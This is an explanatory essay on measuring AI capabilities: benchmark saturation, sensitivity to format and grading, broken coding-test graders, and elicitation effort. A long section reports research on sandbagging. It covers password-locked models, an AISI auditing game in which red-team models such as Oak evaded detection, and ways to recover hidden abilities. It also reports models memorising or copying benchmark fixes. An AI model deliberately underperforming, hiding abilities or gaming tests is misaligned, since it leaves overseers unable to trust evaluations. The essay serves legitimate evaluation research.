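To judge whether Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule, one needs a schedule. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. If this length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where $h_0$ is the length at the start. In November 2025 AISI estimated $d$ at eight months, which means that the length nearly triples each year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

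AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It could hardly have settled the question with its test, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

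Epoch AI tried to get around this by combining about 15 benchmarks, including the two new ones, into one index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI thinks they were misled partly by results from the early version of Mythos Preview and partly by tests that were too easy to show a difference between the models.

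Arriving seven months ahead of the old trend is a large jump, but the trend would have produced a model this good by around November 2026. This doesn't show whether someone could have forecast the jump from earlier results.

The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The programming library curl is a useful check because its maintainers had already examined it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

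Later models have continued to improve on the Firefox test. Anthropic gives the last three of these figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Released | Working exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | almost none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 181 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 |

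After the jump in April, the gains at the top became smaller. Progress may have returned to an ordinary pace after a single break, or it may have stayed just as fast while the test's maximum of 250 limited the gains it could show. On the newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test, which leaves more room for improvement, full hijacks rose from 13 with Mythos 5 to 17 with Mythos 5.1. These numbers are not comparable with the ten from April because Anthropic changed the set of targets.

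Opus 5 is the clearest sign that the April result was not a one-off. It is the cheaper model, and Anthropic says it had no targeted training. Yet within four months of Mythos Preview, it could exploit Firefox in more than half of its attempts. It gained at least partial control in 87% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90%. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its reports because of saturation, and with Mythos 5.1 at 98%, the Firefox test also has little room to measure further improvement.

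## How the form of a test, its grading and its effort change the score

The public hacking tests missed progress mainly because their tasks were too easy. A test can also miss an ability because of how it presents questions, how it grades answers, or how little effort its makers put into getting good answers from the model.

Suppose $P$ is the set of all the ways someone could put a task to a model, each with its own wording, tools and budget, and $T$ is the much smaller set that the testers tried. If $s(p)$ is how well the model does with method $p$, then

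$$\max_{p \in T} s(p) \;\leq\; \max_{p \in P} s(p)$$

The left side is the most the test can reveal, and the right side is the most the model can do. One genuine success is enough to show that the model has an ability, but a failure shows only that none of the methods in $T$ brought it out. Many tests try only one prompt, so $T$ has a single element and the score can be far below what the model can do.

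Erziev's Unicode encodings show how easily a small test can miss an ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood about 7% of them from the bare instruction. About half of testers who tried ten at random would have seen only failures ($0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$) and concluded that the model couldn't read this kind of text. A tester would need 42 random tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on what a run of failures can rule out. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

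$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. After ten, the limit is about 30% (26% without the approximation).

Better elicitation can help more than extra tries. Adding the word "decipher" raised the share of random encodings Claude succeeded on to about 30%. At that rate, ten random encodings would all fail 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for 40 encodings without the hint.

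The rule only works for independent random draws from a defined set. Erziev could draw from a complete list of encodings, but nobody has a list of all the ways to ask a question. Testers choose formats that seem natural to them, and these resemble each other, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A benchmark with 1,000 questions in one format samples only one format. For $n = 1$, the exact formula gives a nearly uninformative upper limit of 95%.

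Reporting only the best score from many formats can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model would get half the questions right on average in every format, and a tester tries 30 formats on 100 questions. If luck varies independently between formats, the best one will score about 60%. The tester can avoid this by using some questions to choose the format and others to measure the score.

A new tool can fix a failure that persists with a bigger budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) separates what a system could do in principle from what it can do within a given budget. If a model sees only one of two coin flips and has to tell whether they match, it can't beat 50% however long it reasons. A tool that reveals the other flip removes this limit.

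### Small changes of format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much scores depend on formatting details that shouldn't matter. They changed capital letters, spacing and punctuation in the labels around a question, or wrote an option as [A] instead of (A). For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and took the difference between the best and worst scores.

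The median difference between formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. The study tested only ten formats, so the true differences must be at least as large. Format could also change which model looked better. When the 13B or 70B version of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

Those models are now old, but a similar problem was still common in 2025. Many tests show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples, changing nothing else. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was no more stable than the 8B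 version.

GPT-4o varied most, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with a question mark. However, its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A tester who picked a character at random would still have scored GPT-4o about nine points below its best, on average.

Models probably misread the layout in some of these cases, because telling Qwen which character separated the examples raised its score by 14 points. But the grading may also be at fault. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) worded the instructions in 12 ways and compared the usual automatic grading with grading by another language model, which judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one.

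On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 25% to 90% under automatic grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The automatic method ignored Gemma's written reply and compared the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Those probabilities can be a poor guide when Gemma would have begun its reply with something other than one of the options.

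Human graders supported the language model's judgements, but they also found more variation than the averages suggest, because gains and losses mostly cancel out in an average. For 27% of questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right. This rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Some of the GPQA changes must be luck, since the researchers used a small model and the questions have only four options.

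*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also suggests that grading affects scores. It covers 140,000 replies from four models that answered the same kinds of questions in five formats. The change in accuracy across formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the reply, and some models were much more sensitive to format than others.

### Formats that make the task harder

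A format can also leave the model less able to solve the problem. Many programs need answers in JSON, a notation that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve 100 competition mathematics problems, either with free written reasoning or in a detailed JSON structure. A third version asked for the same details as JSON did, but in ordinary prose:

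| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Grading can't explain these losses, because Fan's program could read every reply. A tester who used only JSON would have thought Haiku far worse at mathematics than Sonnet, but the two did equally well when they could reason freely.

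Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching the token limit before finishing, but GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Letting a model reason first and fill in the JSON afterwards recovered most of the loss, and in a separate run it raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%. The effect was largest when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a tool, which in practice left it no room to reason. Its score fell to 10%.

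Fan concludes that a format lowers a model's score only slightly when the task is easy for the model, but a lot when the task is near the model's limit. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Haiku and Sonnet did equally well on the competition problems in free text, yet JSON affected their scores very differently.

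Stronger models can lose accuracy too. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when answering in JSON. That is a net loss of seven problems out of 133, so chance may explain part of the drop. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output lowered the scores of every open-weight model it tested, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 cases.

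Answer format seems to matter little on most tasks for the best current models. If Fan is right, it matters most on tasks a model can only just do, which are the tasks a dangerous capability evaluation most needs to measure correctly.

### Graders that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known test of programming, gives a model real software and a description of a fault to repair. Hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

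In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out, such as two further faults in a task whose description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every fault correctly but didn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With so little room left for improvement, this slow rise was weak evidence that progress was stalling.

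Memorization also inflated models' scores on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows that it remembered the setting from the software's later history. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory.

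OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. Many of the tests are too strict, but some are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review found them in 4.1%.

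The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must have passed quite a few of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and in others models may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements. Some models also cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

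### What more effort adds

The largest measured gain from elicitation comes from METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). Kernels are small programs that run AI's basic calculations on graphics chips, and KernelBench tests whether a model can make them faster. In the original results, the best attempts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made the code 1.05 times as fast on average. METR got the same three models to make it 1.81 times as fast.

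METR spent about four weeks of one engineer's time on this. It gave the models documentation and up to 300 attempts per problem, tested their programs, and had them build on the most successful ones. The cost rose from under $1 to as much as $35 per problem, and the results were still improving when METR stopped. METR also removed or changed some flawed tasks, so the comparison may not be exact.

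This task suits repeated attempts unusually well because a program can measure which version is fastest. METR still had to check that the successes were genuine, and it threw out one suspiciously fast program that had reused memory where the correct answer was already stored.

Other experiments found much smaller gains. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a series of actions. OpenAI's training after pretraining had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts and had a second model choose among possible actions. These additions raised the rate only to 38%, and the difference could be due to chance. If this is the METR work that *Frontier Lag* cites, the audit's summary is too strong, because only OpenAI's training produced a gain about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

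METR (2026) also checked whether it had underestimated newer models by using simple scaffolds, the programs that let a model take actions and see the results. It compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither tool clearly changed the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result. While checking the failures, METR found that its grading code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks.

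The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with different token budgets and found that fixed limits systematically understate what agents can do, The Decoder reports. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the limit, the score is a lower bound on its ability. Newer models gained more from large budgets, so AISI warns that a test with a fixed limit can become more misleading as models improve.

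These findings are compatible, because extra tokens help only while a model is still making progress. Large projects that divide into parts probably benefit more than tasks with a single difficult step. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr argues that recent models might saturate some benchmarks if testers spent as much on the models as on human experts, but adds that METR doesn't know where the gains would end. Testers can check whether a budget is too small by raising it, but they have no equally simple way to check whether a prompt nobody has thought of would improve the score.

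### Old models in new papers

People who read academic research to find out what AI can do face a further delay. *Frontier Lag* searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which GPT-5 scores 150, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their test.

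The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and that gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Most papers don't state when the test took place, so the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the real delay was a year, the median gap shrinks to 3.83 points, and in the 746 papers that gave a date, it was 3.52. Researchers may therefore have used fairly up-to-date models more often than the main figure suggests, with slow publication causing much of the lag. Or the researchers who report dates may be more careful in general. Either way, the result is out of date for a reader who wants to know about current models.

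Weak elicitation is harder to measure because papers seldom describe the settings. Among papers with available full text on models that can reason in writing, only 21% reported whether this feature was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model tested.

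The audit found that papers with negative conclusions used models about as far behind the frontier as papers with positive ones. A larger lag in the negative papers would have been one sign that academics underestimate AI because they test old models badly. The audit didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models or better elicitation, so it can't show how many of the negative findings would change.

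### The case that tests overstate

Changing a test's ordinary format seldom raises scores. Regrouping digits helped one model with arithmetic, but unusual tokens, scrambled letters and unfamiliar alphabets usually lower scores. This fits the idea that models do best with the kind of text they have seen most often. It also suggests that ordinary text is already close to the best format for most tasks, so it probably doesn't hide much ability.

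Familiar wording can also make an ability look more general than it is. GPT-4 could sometimes convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it always failed when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers in the formula. A test made up of temperature conversions would have hidden the fact that GPT-4 could do this kind of arithmetic only in one familiar case.

Leaked questions and lax graders can also inflate scores, as can choosing a prompt on the same questions used to report its score. These are strong reasons to distrust high scores on public benchmarks, but weaker reasons to dismiss Mythos Preview's attacks on previously unknown flaws or Claude's identification of unpublished writing, because a model can't have memorised those answers.

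### Which way a score is wrong

The ordinary version of a test understates how good a model is at a task if the model does better on questions it hasn't seen after a change that leaves the problem the same. Fan's models solved more problems when they could reason before filling in the JSON, and METR's models produced faster kernels with more attempts and better tools. Correcting the grader can also raise the score without any change in the model's answers. In all these cases, the ordinary score was too low on a task that people already cared about.

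Ordinary tests had understated only the range of text models could read, which included scrambled sentences and Byzantine musical notation. This could still matter if someone relied on a model being unable to read a certain kind of text, but it isn't evidence that the model is better at biology or hacking than its scores indicate.

Testers can find out whether a score is too high by writing new questions, changing the wording without changing the information, or checking the successful answers by hand. A large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on memory or familiar wording, or that the grader was too generous. But the drop may have another cause if the new questions are harder than the old ones or difficult to read.

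SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct repairs, which hid a skill the model had, and accepted some that the model remembered, which gave it credit for a skill it may lack. These errors don't simply cancel out, so two models with the same total score could differ a good deal in how well they repair unfamiliar software. Only reading the individual answers would show the difference.

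## Experiments that hide a known ability and try to recover it

METR's models were still producing faster kernels when METR stopped, so nobody knows how large that elicitation gap was. A tester can measure the whole gap only if they already know what the model can do. Some researchers have therefore hidden a known ability and checked how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

They usually hide it behind a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained fairly strong models to answer well when a certain sentence appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Without it, a tester sees what looks like a weak model. With it, the researchers can measure what the lock conceals. The share of the hidden ability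 that a method recovers is then

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

where the three scores are those after elicitation, with the lock in place, and with the password. A useless method scores 0% and one that undoes the lock completely scores 100%. The result can exceed 100%, because the password only undoes the lock and may not bring out everything the model can do.

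### Training on a few good answers

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then trained the models on good answers without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

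Training on one kind of problem also restored the ability to solve others. When the researchers hid a model's programming and mathematics abilities behind passwords, training it on examples from one subject usually restored both abilities, even if each had its own password.

Training on poor examples recovered less of the hidden ability, however many examples there were. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have had the same weakness.

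The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to check answers. It often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model had few successes to learn from because it imitated a model that could solve very few of the problems. This reliance on occasional success is a problem for testing abilities that exceed those of human experts, because nobody may be able to write good examples to train on instead.

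### Where prompts failed

Hofstätter and colleagues later compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to a summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), both prompting and further training recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only training recovered the ability to write code. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden states, failed.

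Prompting did much worse in an experiment led by the UK's AISI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test) and on which tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were Llama models with 70 billion parameters that the red team had trained to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises that required tools. Oak's password was the number of spaces used to indent its tool descriptions, which testers would be unlikely to vary.

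The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. The prompts raised the scores of ordinary and locked models by about the same amount, and the team judged only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to release.

The locks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. AISI's red team was trying to defeat the blue team, and it trained Cedar to match the weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token. In a practice round with simpler models, reading the answers and trying different prompts had worked fairly well. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their locks resist clever prompts.

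Training worked much better. One correct answer from a Claude Opus model was enough to raise Cedar above its password score on every task where the researchers tried it. But the blue team still misjudged three of the five models, partly because ordinary models sometimes improved too. One ordinary model gained ten points on a set of very hard science questions.

The blue team also ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, so it failed to identify Oak as underperforming, though it had correctly suspected Oak earlier. Training Oak on other tasks had not raised its hacking score, whereas training Cedar on a single science answer had raised Cedar's by 17 points. Oak was already doing its best on those other tasks, so training on them had no underperformance to correct. Training on one task therefore seems to restore performance on others only when the model is also underperforming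 on the training task.

The results also conflict on whether testers can recover a hidden ability without writing examples for each task. In earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', training a model to stop refusing harmful requests recovered locked abilities. In AISI's experiment, this kind of training recovered none, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used requests much more similar to the test questions.

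### Changing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues argue that steering failed in *The Elicitation Game* because of how the researchers did it. Instead of adding a fixed amount in some direction, they set the hidden state to the value it has when the model is doing its best:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^{*} v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $v$ is the direction in which the locked and unlocked states differ. The subtraction removes the hidden state's value along $v$, as Yang and colleagues did to remove a word, and the last term replaces it with $t^{*}$, the average value with the password. Le and colleagues call this reference-grafting. They apply it at about five layers, which a search program chooses.

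They tested it on school science questions with eleven locked models. These are the shares of the hidden ability that three methods recovered in four of them:

| Model | Grafting | Further training | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 0% |

Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% in two locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% in a Gemma model. It restored the ability to write code in three specialist coding models, but in a general model it recovered only 39% and damaged that model's output.

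In one model, the researchers moved the value gradually from its locked to its unlocked level. The score stayed low for more than half the range, then rose steeply. A tester who changed the value slightly too little would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

Le and colleagues used the password to find $v$ and $t^{*}$ for grafting, but a real tester wouldn't have the password. They needed only two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples, which didn't have to come from the task being tested. When they found the reference value without the password, however, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction they had found by telling a model to answer wrongly also failed against a lock created by training.

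In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding small random numbers to a model's parameters, hoping to damage the lock before the ability. This method needs neither a password nor good answers. The best noisy version of a locked DeepSeek model solved five times as many school math problems as the model without noise. When the model had the password, noise brought no improvement.

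Noise worked much less well in later experiments. It recovered at most 3% of the hidden ability in the eleven models that Le and colleagues tested. In AISI's experiment, the best noisy versions scored on average about 9% higher on tasks where the models were underperforming and 4% higher where they were not. The experiments used different locks and kinds of noise, which may explain some of the difference in results. Ratios also make gains from a low starting score look large, since a rise from 2% to 10% is fivefold.

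Even training does not always recover a hidden ability. Le and colleagues made a harder lock by adding circuit-breaking, which here trained the model to scramble its hidden states whenever the password was missing. With the password, the model still scored within four points of the original, so the ability was there. But grafting made the locked score slightly worse, and further training recovered 19% at most. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, cite *The Elicitation Game* as evidence that training also works on locks harder than a password. The two groups may have trained differently, but at least one kind of training failed to recover an ability the model certainly had.

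### Abilities that nobody hid

A model can also have an ability that nobody has hidden but that ordinary prompts don't yet bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image-generating models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. At many points during training, they asked the models for a small blue circle.

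With ordinary prompts, some of the five models could draw small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and others never could. Two other methods worked in all five models from about 6,000 steps on. One changed the model's internal representation of the request to add more "blue" and "small". The other exaggerated the color in the request itself, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data.

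Before that point, neither method worked. This suggests that steering didn't simply draw the blue circle for the model, since it should then have worked earlier too. The models seem to have learned to combine size and color first, and only later to connect this skill to ordinary requests. To test this, the researchers replaced the part that processes requests in earlier versions of a model with the same part from the fully trained version. With this change, the model could draw small blue circles from about the same point in training at which steering began to work.

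Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities. They trained a model without any pictures of women in hats. Ordinary prompts never produced one in 2 million training steps, but steering began to do so after about 500,000. These models are small, generate pictures, and combine two simple features, so the experiment shows that such a delay can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is in language models.

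For language models, the best evidence comes from training without correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training data, for example by marking solutions to math problems as true or false. Their program searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions (two different answers to one problem can't both be right), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

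With ordinary prompts, the base models often did no better than guessing. After training on their own labels, they judged mathematics and common misconceptions about as well as models trained on the correct labels. Nobody had given them the correct answers, so they must already have known a good deal about which answers were right. The method also reached 80% accuracy at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, while people managed about 60%.

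The researchers also designed a task to defeat their method. They asked Llama 70B to choose the better of two poems without revealing their rule that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance. Llama 70B can certainly find the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing in the task indicated that the word mattered. Wen and colleagues call such a concept not "salient" to the model. Their method finds the most natural reading of a task, so it is unlikely to uncover an ability nobody would think to ask for.

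### How much a lock resembles an unplanned ability

A deliberately locked ability may be easier to recover than an unplanned one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their locked models to respond to the password by imitating a copy of the same model that had special training in the task, so the right behavior was probably easy to elicit. They warn that natural hidden abilities may be less salient and take more examples to bring out.

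The locks may also have been fragile. On two of the four tasks, scores rose slightly even when the researchers trained the locked models on more of the weak answers they already imitated. To test whether a deeper lock would hold better, the researchers trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Some models learned the lock from the beginning, and others learned it after the task. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but this was still a small amount.

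In another respect, an unplanned ability may be easier to recover than a locked one, because a lock pushes the model towards weak answers. Nothing pushed Claude 3.7 Sonnet away from reading Unicode encodings, and using the word "decipher" in the prompt greatly increased the number it could read. Which kind of ability is easier to recover probably depends on how close the ordinary request comes to triggering the unplanned one.

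The larger difference is that the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They had the questions, the correct answers and a grading method. Even AISI's blue team had a list of five tasks, and it still missed Oak because it didn't train on the right one. Before April 2026, nobody testing a Claude model would have had a reason to train it to say who wrote an unpublished essay. The experiments therefore measure how well a tester can recover a suspected ability, but not how hard it is to suspect the ability in the first place.

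### Teaching or revealing

When training raises a score, it may have taught the model something new. In AISI's experiment, for example, one demonstration brought most of the models close to 100% at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstration. Those gains don't show whether a model could already play well.

Oak's hacking score is harder to interpret. The password raised it by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, almost three times as much as the lock had hidden. A single demonstration is unlikely to have taught the model much about hacking. More likely, it showed Oak a better way to use its tools, and the original Llama model was already underperforming on this test before it was locked.

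The amount of training data is the most obvious clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure how much useful information a model takes from it:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{final}} \right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is its average error on new questions after training. Both measure how many bits of information the model would need to correct its prediction. If the answers in the training data are random, the model can memorise them but gets no better at new questions, and the expected total is zero.

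One example can be enough when the model already has the skill and the example only has to show which skill to use. The correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", depending on what the questioner wants, and a single example shows which. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and an example fits only one of them, that example removes all ten bits of uncertainty.

Teaching usually takes more, because the examples have to cover the whole skill. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts and each example contains one of them at random. A model that knows none of the facts will need about 519 examples on average to see them all:

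$$100 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519$$

In this simple picture, revealing an ability gives a large gain from the first few examples and little afterwards, while teaching one keeps helping until the examples have covered most of the task. Measurements on real models seem to fit this picture. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement in score from full training.

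Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the amount of added information differently. They looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any compressed prompt, training examples or new parameters as part of the program:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

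where $\theta$ is the model, $P$ the program, $T$ the task and $\delta$ the score to reach. On the school math problems of GSM8K, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is far too little to contain a course in arithmetic and English. The researchers also tried their methods on a smaller Olmo model with random parameters, which never got beyond 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

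A small program is therefore strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Finding only a large one is weak evidence that it didn't, because someone may later find a shorter program. The base model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its parameters, to reach its best score on the same problems. Some of this was probably new learning, but the measurement can't show how much. Even in a model that certainly had the ability, Greenblatt's team needed hundreds of examples to unlock its performance on MMLU.

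When the amount of training data is misleading, its content can help show whether the model already had an ability. Tic-tac-toe took only one example, but that example contained the winning moves. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is a fair test of what it knows, whereas giving it a French-English dictionary supplies the ability. The word "decipher" gave no information about how an encoding worked, so it must have brought out an ability Claude already had. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the only clues to an invented code were the examples in the prompt, so the models learned the code from them.

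Donoway and colleagues point out that a model's first few training examples may mainly teach it how to format its answers, and the quick improvement can look like the recovery of a hidden ability. They recommend measuring only the part of the answer that depends on the skill. Another check would be to train a second copy of the model on answers in the same format but with the wrong content. If its score rises nearly as much as that of the copy trained on correct answers, most of the gain came from learning the format.

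## Studies that try to forecast abilities, and the margins safety rules allow

Testers can only draw an ability out of a model that already exists. Developers and governments would like to know what a model will be able to do sooner, ideally before a company spends months training it. How well anyone can predict this depends partly on whether abilities grow gradually or appear in jumps.

### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

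In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, argued that some abilities jump as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. One of their examples was unscrambling the letters of a word, where scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

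Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored no better than chance, while Google's PaLM, trained with about five times as much computing power, scored above it. Before PaLM, an observer could reasonably have concluded that models of this kind would never manage the task.

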